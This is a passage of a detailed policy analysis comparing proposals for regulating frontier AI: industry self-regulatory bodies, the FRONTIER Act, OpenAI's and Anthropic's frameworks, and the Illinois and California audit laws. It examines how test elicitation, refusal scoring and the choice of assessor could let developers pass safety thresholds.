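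The executives who objected had competitive interests, but their complaint was reasonable. A body that chooses its members, writes their tests and sets the passing score could seriously harm a company with little influence on its board. A statute that had the government choose the members and set the passing score would have answered much of the complaint.

### What the plans leave out

None of the plans contains a list of subjects that the industry body may not regulate, as the grid statute does.

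| Decision | June order | Google | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models the rules cover | NSA director | 10²⁶ FLOP, then a test by NIST or the FARO | The body |
| How to test them | Government agencies | The FARO, with government experts | The body, with agencies and national laboratories on national security |
| When a model is too risky to release | No rule | Each developer at first, later unclear | The body, once its test is compulsory |
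| Money developers must hold against harm | None | None | None |

The Treasury plan is missing from the table because Bloomberg's account does not settle any of these points.

Google would keep some matters outside the FARO's remit. National security agencies would continue to get early access to models with advanced hacking skills, and Congress and existing regulators would handle chatbots for children, copyright, privacy and other everyday uses of AI. Gondwe objects that this division directs lawmakers' attention to dramatic dangers and leaves slower harms, such as local newspapers' loss of income, to laws that fit them badly. That is a fair criticism of Google's policy on everyday AI, but giving those subjects to a body partly run by AI developers would hardly help.

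Even within Google, proposals differ on whether government or the standards body should handle watermarks on AI-generated images. Google wants Congress to require them, while Hassabis would have the standards body check for them in its assessments. Google also says the federal government should lead on AI matters important to national security, but it doesn't say which powers the states would keep. Congress settled both kinds of question, the industry body's role and the states' powers, in the statute for the grid.

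Supporters and critics have suggested several ways to control the body. Hoefer would let it investigate failures and recommend action, but a federal supervisor would approve, reject or rewrite its binding rules and review serious penalties before they took effect. Congress would have to renew any compulsory scheme after five years. Gondwe wants a majority of public-interest directors and a law that requires the industry to fund the body and puts the money under independent management. He is particularly troubled that Google wants to balance safety against "speed to market in a global race", since a regulator must be able to delay a release when the evidence is incomplete. Nguyen and colleagues want the body to have guaranteed access to models, because developers now grant access one release at a time and on their own terms.

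These proposals would make the body harder to capture, but they concern the regulator's money, not the developers'. Neither Hoefer nor Gondwe proposes that developers carry insurance or hold a reserve. Of the plans, Hassabis's comes closest to a capital-like requirement. He suggests that the body encourage "sufficient resourcing for safety and security research", but he names no amount and would not make it compulsory. Google would require developers to have plans for responding to serious incidents, but not to hold the money to carry them out.

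Google accepts a financial duty elsewhere in its white paper. It has signed a pledge that data centers will pay for the energy and infrastructure they need, so that other customers do not, and it supports putting the pledge into federal law. A similar principle for accidents would require developers to show that they could pay for damage their models might cause. The white paper's omission of such a requirement is not surprising, because it would cost Google money and the amount would be much harder to calculate than the price of a power line.

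Sacks, one of the strongest opponents of new regulation, said in September that existing product-liability and fraud laws were largely sufficient for AI models. Those laws may be sufficient for moderate accidents, but they do not require a developer to hold enough money to pay for a very large one.

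## Two scholarly designs that divide the rules for frontier AI

Google, Hassabis and Bessent left open most questions about who would write which rule, but two legal scholars have answered more of them. Mark Thomas, whose April article Google cited, wants one industry body with broad powers under one supervisor. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, who wrote the Cato Institute essay, wants several bodies with narrower powers, each under an existing agency.

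### Thomas's single body

In the July version of his plan, Thomas has the SRO draft the safety rules and tests, while the supervisor approves them and decides which companies must join. The supervisor could designate an individual company that had clearly arranged its affairs to avoid the rules. It would also approve the SRO's budget and could penalize the SRO for neglecting enforcement. Thomas would build the supervisor around CAISI and keep it in the Commerce Department but separate from NIST. He thinks the SEC lacks the technical knowledge and security clearances to judge cyber and biological dangers.

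The supervisor, not the SRO, would write the rules for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Their developers may be abroad and have no reason to comply, so the duties would fall on companies that run the models in the United States. The supervisor could test these models at public expense and keep a registry of those that passed. A company running a registered model would have to attest, under penalty, that it had not retrained the model to weaken its safeguards or make it more dangerous.

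Another good reason to keep open-weight models away from the SRO is that its members sell models that compete with free ones. Thomas is less cautious about closed foreign models. He would let cloud companies offer one only after the SRO had certified it, although its developer would have no vote. He argues that foreign companies should not write American rules and that their staff could not get security clearances. Both points are reasonable, but a body run partly by American developers would still decide whether a foreign rival could sell to American businesses. The supervisor could issue those certificates too.

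The supervisor could ask the SRO for a rule by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate, but it could edit rules only on the subjects that the statute gives the SRO. Thomas wants this limit because he expects any supervisor to follow the party in power, now that the President can remove the heads of independent agencies at will. The supervisor would also have to take public comment on its requests and give reasons for its rules, and courts could review disputes.

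These limits would stop a supervisor from using a rule on biological testing to regulate a chatbot's political opinions. They would do less to stop the supervisor from weakening the biological test to help a favored company, because biological testing is a subject the SRO may regulate. A court could still reject the change if the supervisor's reasons were poor.

Enforcement would cover a model's whole life, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release, and would include models that a developer uses only internally. The examiners would be separate from the staff who design the tests. Thomas's April plan would have let the SRO itself suspend a model and fine its developer. His July plan leaves suspensions and large fines mainly to the supervisor, which is closer to what *Alpine* seems to require. However, he presents this as a natural division of labor and does not forbid the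 SRO from imposing heavier sanctions.

### The board as a guard against capture

Thomas's April plan gave every member company a seat on the board. By July he thought this would make the board too large, and he wanted members to elect a smaller group of industry governors. He would still accept one seat per founding company for a transitional period. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. All governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

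On a board like FINRA's, with 12 independent governors and 10 from industry, a motion needs 12 votes, so industry governors who vote together need to persuade only two independents. Nguyen and colleagues also describe a concern about "composition drift", in which public members' changing conflicts of interest gradually move a board away from public priorities.

Thomas's method of choosing independent governors makes this problem worse. A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose candidates, and each would need votes from a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independents. The supervisor could veto a candidate but not appoint one. Thomas wants independent governors whom the industry respects, but on a board with 10 industry governors, five could block a candidate by withholding their votes. They would probably block the people most likely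 to favor strict tests. It would be safer to consult industry on the candidates and leave the final vote to the independents.

Making the board independent of industry also leaves open whom it answers to. Washington Examiner's *The fifth branch of government needs to go*, an opinion article, complains that FINRA's board chooses its own successors and is accountable to neither voters nor Congress. Representative Ann Wagner told a hearing that a board drawn mostly from outside the industry raised concerns about accountability, according to InvestmentNews' *Bipartisan lawmakers bash Finra*. Hester Peirce, who later became an SEC commissioner, had already concluded that FINRA was "not self-regulation after all" (Peirce (2017), in *The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority*). Thomas regards the board's protection from presidential removal as an advantage, but Morgan considers it a constitutional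 defect because people who exercise executive power must answer to the President.

The board's composition would have less effect on the tests, which technical staff would draft with help from engineers on loan from member companies before the board voted on them. Thomas wants governors with AI fluency, judgment and political skill, closer to activist investors than to eminent academics. Such people might well notice that a rule favored one company, but could miss that a test gave models too little time to demonstrate their capabilities. The SRO therefore also needs conflict rules for the drafters. For example, an engineer on loan from a developer should not choose the settings for a test that the developer's next model will take.

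### Frazier's specialized bodies

Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, argues that a single organization that writes tests, investigates companies, judges disputes and imposes penalties would attract so much federal supervision that it would lose its speed. He would divide the work by type of danger. A private body for hacking risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI's capability thresholds and minimum evaluation would apply to all of these private bodies.

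The private bodies could revise their technical standards continuously. They might issue provisional certificates and recommend repairs under published criteria, while government would make coercive decisions or review them before they took effect. Developers could skip tests that are irrelevant to a single-purpose model, so the developer of a model that only designs industrial enzymes might not have to pay for a hacking evaluation. Evaluators could audit each other, and agencies could publish the evaluators' records and intervene when an evaluator repeatedly missed serious risks.

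The plan suits specialized models better than general-purpose ones, because general-purpose models would have to go through several bodies. Frazier does not explain what would happen if one body cleared a model and another objected. He includes loss of control among the real dangers but names no agency to handle it, and no agency has obvious experience with it. He also recognizes that developers might look for the most lenient body. CAISI's minimum would limit this, but developers could still gain by choosing an easier evaluator above that minimum. Frazier does not say who would pay the evaluators. If developers paid the ones they chose, the arrangement would look much like the one that failed with credit ratings.

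The two designs divide the main decisions as follows.

| Matter | Thomas | Frazier |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers or models the rules cover | Supervisor, starting at 10²⁶ FLOP | CAISI, by capability |
| Test method | SRO drafts, supervisor approves | Specialized bodies, above CAISI's minimum |
| Pass mark | SRO drafts, supervisor approves | Not stated; CAISI's minimum could include it |
| Release decision | SRO applies the tests; developer may appeal to the supervisor and then a court | An agency makes any decision to block, or reviews it before it takes effect |
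| Suspension after release | Mainly the supervisor | An agency, or a body subject to prior agency review |
| Fines | Supervisor handles large ones | An agency, or a body subject to prior agency review |
| Budget | SRO sets it, supervisor approves it | Not stated |

The two designs differ most in how they treat a refused release. Under Thomas's plan, a developer whose model fails has to appeal, whereas under Frazier's, the refusal has no legal force until an agency reviews it. Frazier's rule is legally safer after *Alpine*.

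Thomas has the much better plan for funding the SRO. In April he proposed charging developers, but in July he proposed a levy on companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. A levy of 0.1 percent on $200 billion of computing, for example, would raise $200 million a year without making the SRO dependent on any one developer. The statute would set a minimum and a maximum rate, though Thomas suggests no figures.

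### Five decisions behind one threshold

Somebody has to make at least five decisions to apply the biological-risk threshold in Thomas's April hypothetical, even though it looks like one number. The examples in this table are invented.

| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Tolerated risk | A model must not let an untrained person do dangerous work that now requires a trained virologist |
| Benchmark | 100 problems about laboratory methods |
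| Testing effort | How many attempts, which tools and how much computing the model gets |
| Pass mark | A score of no more than 60 |
| Consequence | Above 60, the developer may not release the model until it has reduced the danger |

Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full abilities. Suppose Congress writes the tolerated risk, the pass mark and the consequence into law, and lets the SRO choose the benchmark and the amount of elicitation. Under light testing, the model gets one attempt at each problem and no tools, and it solves 55 of the 100. Under thorough testing, it gets ten attempts, a web search and software for analyzing data, and it solves 68. These scores are also invented. The model passes the first test and fails the second, though the legal limit is 60 in both. By choosing the method, the SRO would decide whether the developer could release the model.

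The light test would not even show reliably that the model was below the limit. If the problems are a random sample of those the SRO could have asked, the 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the share of problems solved and n the number of problems. With p = 0.55 and n = 100, the margin is about 9.8 points, so the result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 45 to 65. With 400 problems, the range would narrow to between 50.1 and 59.9, just under the limit. A law that required the whole range to be below 60 would give developers a reason to want longer tests, whereas a law that looked only at the score would let a lucky model through.

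Setting the pass mark at 60 also assumes that the score corresponds to the tolerated risk. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that the Virology Capabilities Test measures practical knowledge, not whether someone could complete the laboratory work or how much a model would help them. A moderate-sounding limit can also be very lenient. On a related test about human pathogens, 31 percent is already above the median score of expert biologists answering questions in their own fields, so a limit of 60 would allow a model to score nearly twice as high as a typical expert.

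### How much elicitation changes a score

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute measured how larger token allowances affected the scores of up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Increasing the allowance from one million to ten million tokens raised scores on a set of hard mathematics problems by about 12 percentage points on average. Scores on a broad test of expert knowledge rose by a similar amount when the allowance went from 64,000 to five million tokens. But the gain was 1.3 points or less on two software benchmarks and a medical one.

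Letting models submit more than one answer raised scores by 6 to 17 points on all five benchmarks where the researchers examined it. Part of this gain depends on the scoring method, since the researchers counted each model's best submission and most scores were lower when they counted only the first or last. A 13-point difference like the invented one is therefore realistic for some tests. However, none of the seven benchmarks measured the ability to help with biological weapons, so the size of the effect there is uncertain.

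The software around a model can affect its score even more than the token allowance. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on a set of puzzle games when it had to rely on notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 percent when the software preserved its earlier reasoning and summarized long conversations. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 rather than $26,000, so testers cannot assume that a more expensive test is more thorough.

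OpenAI had already complained about the standard version of this test. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model scored 13.3 percent on the public games with the official software and 38.3 percent after the company changed two settings. OpenAI had a good technical argument and a commercial reason to make it, since a high score on puzzles is good publicity. On a test of dangerous abilities, a developer would benefit from the settings that produced the lower score, and its own engineers would be the most likely to know which settings those were.

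A testing budget can also favor one developer over another. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a test of hacking skills with budgets from $1 to $10 per task, Claude Opus 4.5 did relatively badly on small budgets because it cost more per token, but could get the best results with a large enough budget. A rule that allowed only $1 per task would therefore understate the danger of an expensive model. Competing developers would have reason to object, unless stricter testing would make their own models fail too. On one of the biology tests in the Beam report, the five leading models scored within one percentage point of each other, so a small change in method could move all five across a limit.

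A larger token allowance does not always raise a model's score. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that used up its allowance on about 81 percent of the hacking tasks it failed, but hardly improved with a much larger one. It may have spent the extra tokens repeating approaches that did not work.

Testers also have to decide how to score a model's refusals of dangerous tasks. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) corrected their biology scores for refusals and marked results with many refusals as less reliable. On one of their three tasks, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) instead counted refusals as zero when they tested models alone on one set of virology tasks. Suppose a model refuses 40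 of 100 problems and solves 45 of the other 60. It scores 45 percent if refusals count as failures and 75 percent if they are left out, so the scoring method alone would determine whether it exceeds a limit of 60 percent.

Counting refusals as failures makes some sense for a well-protected model that people can use only through its developer's website. It makes little sense for an open-weight model, whose users can train the refusals away, or for a law meant to guard against theft of the model. Refusals may give weak protection even when no one has trained them away. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, about 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information from the models despite safeguards.

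That study also found that beginners who could use AI models were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet, but the models alone often did better still. So a test of what beginners achieve with a model would often produce a lower score than a test of the model itself. Both tests are reasonable ways to measure risk. The study was fairly small, however, and people may become better at using models.

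*Frontier Lag* (2026) says that a claim about a model's abilities is really a claim about a testing configuration if it omits the elicitation method. A legal limit has the same weakness if the law does not control the elicitation method.

### Whether approval gives the public control

Thomas's July plan would give the supervisor formal control by requiring its approval for every new rule. But if a rule were general, the supervisor could approve it without reviewing the important choices. A rule requiring testers to use "suitable tools and sufficient computing" would let the SRO's staff choose later between the light test and the thorough one. The statute should therefore define a rule to include the token allowance, the number of attempts, the tools, the treatment of refusals and the scoring.

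The supervisor would also need staff who understood what they were approving. CAISI has a budget of $15 million a year, according to the think tank IFP. At Thomas's benchmark of $1 million for each good engineer, the whole budget would pay for 15 engineers. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that an enlarged CAISI would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, and Representative Jay Obernolte thinks CAISI needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. By comparison, the SEC has about as many employees as FINRA, though it does much besides supervising FINRA.

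CAISI also lacks authority and influence, though it has the right expertise, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The article reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved in the government's decisions about Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in 2026. Thomas does not say how he would fund the supervisor. Giving it a share of his computing levy would be sensible, because otherwise the SRO could have a secure income while the agency checking its work had to ask Congress for money every year.

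Thomas rejects another proposal, to have government-organized experts judge private auditors only by their results, partly because the experts would have to develop and run their own tests to check the auditors. The supervising agency in his own plan would also have to develop and run its own tests. His plan partly solves this problem, though he doesn't say so, because an agency that tested open-weight models itself would have staff who knew how such tests can go wrong.

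Even a less expert agency can judge some methods, because checking a test is easier than inventing one. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a model's scores over a range of computing budgets. If the SRO had to report that its model scored 55 with one million tokens, 63 with ten million and 68 with 100 million, an official who could not have designed the test could still see that the score was rising and that the SRO had chosen the only budget that produced a pass. Flat scores would not prove that the model was safe, since poor software can hold down its score at every budget, so the supervisor would need to retest some models with a different setup. If the ARC Prize runs are a fair guide, the computing for a retest might cost tens of thousands of dollars, so the shortage of skilled staff would be a bigger obstacle.

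Frazier's minimum evaluation would control the method before any private body had written a test. CAISI would need new powers to impose it. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the unit's new name, lists voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations among its tasks. A minimum would also become more lenient over time if nobody updated it. The usual allowance for the mathematics benchmark had already risen from 100,000 tokens to one million before the AI Security Institute found large gains from another tenfold increase. Fixed token budgets also appear to understate newer models' abilities more than older ones'.

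Frazier also expects existing agencies to supervise well because they already know their fields, which is partly right. Health officials could judge whether a benchmark covered the laboratory skills that matter, but their knowledge of viruses would not help them notice that a software setting had hidden half of a model's ability. They would need CAISI's help with elicitation even in Frazier's design.

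A better way to use officials' knowledge would be for the supervisor to define the attacker and the SRO to design a test to match. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one developer already linked its elicitation effort to the resources of likely attackers, but had not specified those resources. The supervisor could specify, for example, an attacker with $1 million, six months and a stolen copy of the model. Officials can judge which attackers the public needs protection from without being able to build the test. The SRO's engineers would then have to show that one attempt without tools fairly represented what such an attacker could do.

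Nguyen and colleagues would rely less on scores and instead certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, because models change and a test result describes a model only on the date it was tested. Any single setting would then matter less. But a developer with excellent processes could still train a dangerous model, and the supervisor would need a way to decide that it must not be released.

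The limits Thomas places on edits could also make it hard to correct a weak test quickly. If the supervisor wanted to raise the allowance from one million tokens to ten million, it would have to give its reasons and perhaps defend them in court against the SRO's better-paid experts, while developers released models under the old test. The statute could let the supervisor immediately order a more thorough test of one model and forbid its release until the results arrived, without changing the general rule. Hoefer argues in the Washington Examiner that federal review must be "load-bearing rather than nominal". This power would probably do more to achieve that than the right to edit a rule months later.

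## Government-set standards with private assessors: OpenAI's blueprint, the FRONTIER Act and state laws

Thomas and Frazier both let private bodies help write the tests. Under another approach, government writes the standard and private firms only check whether each developer meets it. Developers would get no vote on the rules, so they could not set thresholds to suit themselves. But most of the American bills and laws of 2026 require these checks without setting a standard for developers to meet.

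### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2, 2026) would have CAISI set most safety standards and certify private assessors. Once it had enough staff, CAISI would also evaluate the most capable models before their public release. It could recommend safeguards but could not "approve or block deployments". Developers would decide whether to release their models, and would have to publish the findings and their responses to them.

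If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. For example, if four developers submitted models in the same month and CAISI had the staff to test only three, the fourth could be released untested. The rule protects developers from government delays, but it would also let Congress end most of the evaluations by cutting CAISI's budget. OpenAI asks Congress to fund CAISI properly and let it hire quickly.

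OpenAI argues that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules for AI, which is hard to reconcile with leaving every release to the developer. A bad published result might put off some customers, but a developer racing a competitor could accept losing them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI had given far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on measurement methods, thresholds or the institutions that would assess models.

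Eight days later, Anthropic published its own framework (Anthropic, 2026). It would cover developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the same figure as the EU's, and who have more than $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in spending. Developers would test their models for biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. Every six months they would publish a report on the overall risk, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of it.

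Anthropic thinks there should eventually be a way to block dangerous models, and offers legislatures several options. An agency could seek fines or a ban on further releases if a developer skipped an evaluation, hired an unqualified evaluator or gave the evaluator too little access. It could also act if the developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. An optional safeguard would bar the agency from acting on its own risk assessment, so officials who thought a model was dangerous could not act if the developer and a qualified evaluator both disagreed. The framework does not define "significant", so the evaluator would largely control the threshold.

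### Which developers the FRONTIER Act covers

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) sets out this approach in much more detail. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it adds duties as companies get bigger.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
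|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each model it releases; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire an independent verification organization (IVO) for continuing assessment |

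A company has to exceed both the revenue and the spending thresholds to enter a higher tier. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion but earned nothing would stay in the lowest tier and would not need a framework, an auditor or an IVO. If it used its models only internally, it would not have to publish reports on them. Anthropic's framework would cover this laboratory because high spending alone is enough to qualify. Congress could close the gap by dropping the revenue test, since a company that can spend $10 billion on AI can afford an assessor.

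The Commerce Department could raise any of these figures by regulation but could not lower them. The bill requires it to consider more efficient training methods, but these usually justify a lower FLOP threshold, which only Congress could set. This restriction prevents officials from gradually extending the Act to small companies, but it may also cause the Act to miss a growing number of dangerous models.

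### Who sets each threshold

The bill divides the other decisions among Congress, Commerce, the IVOs and the developers.

| Matter | Who decides |
|---|---|
| What counts as a catastrophe | Congress: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
| What a safety framework must contain | Congress lists the topics; Commerce sets minimum requirements |
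| The level of risk at which the developer acts | The developer, in its framework |
| How an IVO tests whether safeguards are adequate | The IVO proposes its methods; Commerce approves them when it grants a license |
| Whether safeguards are adequate | The IVO, under a general test written by Congress |
| Whether to release a model | The developer, unless the Secretary of Commerce issues an emergency order |
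| Money held against harm | Nobody; the bill requires none |

Any competent third party can do the annual audit if it and the developer have no financial interest in each other. The auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework. An IVO, which needs a license from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough.

By the bill's definition, safeguards are good enough if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The simplest way to apply this is to require

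B > p × L

where B is the value of the expected benefits, p the probability of a catastrophe and L the loss it would cause. Suppose a model offers $20 billion in benefits and could cause a $1 trillion catastrophe. An IVO that puts the probability at 1 percent gets an expected loss of $10 billion and approves the safeguards. Another that puts it at 3 percent gets $30 billion and rejects them. Nobody can yet measure such a probability that precisely, so the result would depend mostly on the assessor's judgment.

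The test also allows more risk from more valuable models. If the benefits were $200 billion, a model would pass even with a 15 percent chance of the same catastrophe, because the expected harm would be $150 billion (0.15 × $1 trillion). The bill does not specify whose benefits count. Many of them would go to the developer and its customers, while anyone might be a victim.

An IVO would report to the developer and Commerce at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems, and the IVO would then have seven days to judge whether the plan is enough. A developer that refuses access or fails to respond could owe up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill has no explicit penalty for a developer that responds on time but does too little, though Commerce's regulations must cover when corrective action is mandatory. Developers would not need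 an IVO's approval before releasing a model.

This arrangement avoids most of the constitutional problems with private enforcement. The IVO reports and recommends, but a public official decides whether to stop a model, so a developer would not face the kind of expulsion by a private body that the court blocked in *Alpine*.

### The emergency power

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary could also act without a referral.

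A provisional order could take effect immediately and last up to 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and willful violations could be punished by up to 10 years in prison.

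This power may be broader than its name suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a disaster. Under a literal reading, a risk that exists today is imminent even if the disaster is years away. The Secretary could then stop a model that an IVO had approved, since a model can carry a material risk and still offer benefits that outweigh it. A court might insist on urgency, but Congress could remove the ambiguity by requiring that the disaster itself be likely to happen soon.

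If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, a final order must include an assessment that uses them. But the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish any. Developers could therefore face the same uncertainty as in June 2026, when officials created what Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls a de facto licensing scheme.

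The bill would let federal officials, including the President, restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's own procedure. Officials might still use export controls and give a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival.

### The bill's prospects and Gottheimer's alternative

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The House referred the bill to two committees on July 23, and LegiScan showed no further action by September. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

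The July bill grew out of a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, which the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed within hours of its release in June, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). IAPP's *A View from DC* reported that the draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year to set standards and oversee the IVOs. The July bill doesn't authorize any such sum, so the new Under Secretary would have to judge each IVO's methods with whatever money Congress provided later, which could easily be too little.

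Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill would override state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets of this ban. The ban does not mention insurance, so a state could apparently still require developers to carry it. But if the state also required an outside safety assessment before a developer could buy the insurance, it might violate the ban on state audit rules.

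In June, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who co-chairs a House commission on AI, called voluntary assessments insufficient, according to *Rep. Gottheimer's Call for Mandatory AI Assessment Frameworks* (Miller, 2026). By September he was calling for mandatory government review of the most advanced models and arguing that third-party audits alone were not enough, according to Amuse on X, an opinion newsletter that cites the Washington Examiner. The newsletter adds that OpenAI's lobbyists were supporting parts of the FRONTIER Act.

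Under Gottheimer's plan, developers could not choose a lenient assessor, and voters would know whom to blame for a bad decision. But the agency would need far more staff than CAISI has, and it would still need a definition of an acceptable model.

Two other proposals would have a public body write the standard that a model has to meet. Representative Sam Liccardo, in *AI Doesn't Need Regulator, It Needs Referee*, would have CAISI define the best safety practices for each kind of risk and identify the models that meet them. Those models would be protected from liability under state law for that risk. This protection is risky because victims could go uncompensated if CAISI's practices turned out to be too weak. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* proposes a license for every frontier model, with approved auditors applying standards from a neutral technical agency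 such as NIST.

### What Illinois and California enacted

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Its law, SB 315, takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The earlier laws in California and New York only require a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). The Illinois auditor must evaluate whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, assess its internal controls and identify material deviations (Cooley, 2026).

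According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. That settles little about what developers must do, because auditing standards cover how to gather and check evidence. In financial reporting, separate accounting principles determine what the accounts must show, such as when a company may count a sale as revenue. In the United States, a private board overseen by the SEC writes those principles, so a company can't invent its own. Illinois has no public equivalent of these principles for AI safety. The legislature requires developers to have a framework, but each developer decides most of what it promises there, and the auditor checks the developer against those promises.

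California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. SB 813 directs a state agency to publish criteria by 2028 for designating auditors as IVOs. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, so an IVO largely sets the standard it applies. Developers do not have to hire an IVO. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses if the payment does not depend on the result.

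The legislature weakened the bill before passing it. According to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed under the original bill that certified developers had taken reasonable care. A later version would have required a state commission to develop standards for assessing AI systems. The final law has neither provision, so Thomas's description of the bill is out of date. A court may consider an audit as evidence but need not treat it as conclusive. Safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will join working groups that help the agency identify standards, so California may still get a public standard. The law does not require the agency to decide how safe a model must be.

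AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. These rules on auditors' conduct might catch an auditor who owns shares in a developer, but they would not help an honest auditor decide how much biological risk is acceptable.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers state bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest bills failed, while the more modest ones, which mirrored industry practice, became law. This may help explain why Illinois has auditors check whether developers follow their own frameworks.

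### How a developer could pass

Suppose a developer's framework forbids it to release a model that scores above 50 percent on a test of biological knowledge, and its new model scores 58 percent. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer could raise its limit to 60 percent and release the model. It would have to publish the new framework and, within 30 days, a justification. The auditor would compare the release with the revised limit and might find no violation. A very large developer's IVO could object that the new limit was inadequate, but a developer with $4 billion in revenue over three years would not need an IVO.

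Commerce could probably prevent this through its minimum requirements for frameworks. For example, it could make developers wait 60 days before relying on a weakened limit, or set a maximum score itself. The bill does not clearly require either, and the sponsors' summary describes Commerce's rulemaking power as narrow, so a developer might challenge a maximum score in court.

Audits of this kind also give developers a reason to promise less. A developer that promises to stop at 40 percent is more likely to break its promise than one that promises to stop at 80 percent, so the more cautious developer takes the greater legal risk. The audits would still help catch developers that claim to follow procedures they ignore, and would leave a public record of each weakened promise.

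IVOs are meant to solve this problem by judging the framework itself, but under the bill the developer chooses its IVO. If each of n assessors has a probability q of approving a doubtful framework, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one would approve it is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each of five assessors independently has a 30 percent chance of approving a developer, the chance that at least one would approve is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. A developer that could learn their views before hiring one would therefore usually get approval, even if all five were honest. If the government assigned an assessor at random, the chance would be 30 percent. Real assessors would share some methods and make similar judgments, so the difference would probably be smaller. Anthropic suggests having agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases. The FRONTIER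 Act has no such provision, and adding one would cost little.

The bill does give IVOs a reason to be strict. Commerce must revoke an IVO's license if the models it verified prove inadequately safe, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. But an IVO may lose its license only years after verifying a model, whereas a dissatisfied client can leave at the end of a contract. Very few companies would be large enough to need an IVO, so an IVO that lost one client could lose much of its income. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

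Very large developers would have to hire an IVO within a year after Commerce licenses the first one able to take on work. If Commerce licensed none, the duty would never begin, and if it licensed only one, every very large developer would have to use it. Amuse on X worries that a shortage of assessors would cause bottlenecks and suggests letting developers take valid evidence from one assessor to another. This would save time, but it would also make it easier to leave a strict assessor for a lenient one.

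### Whether the methods are too young to fix in law

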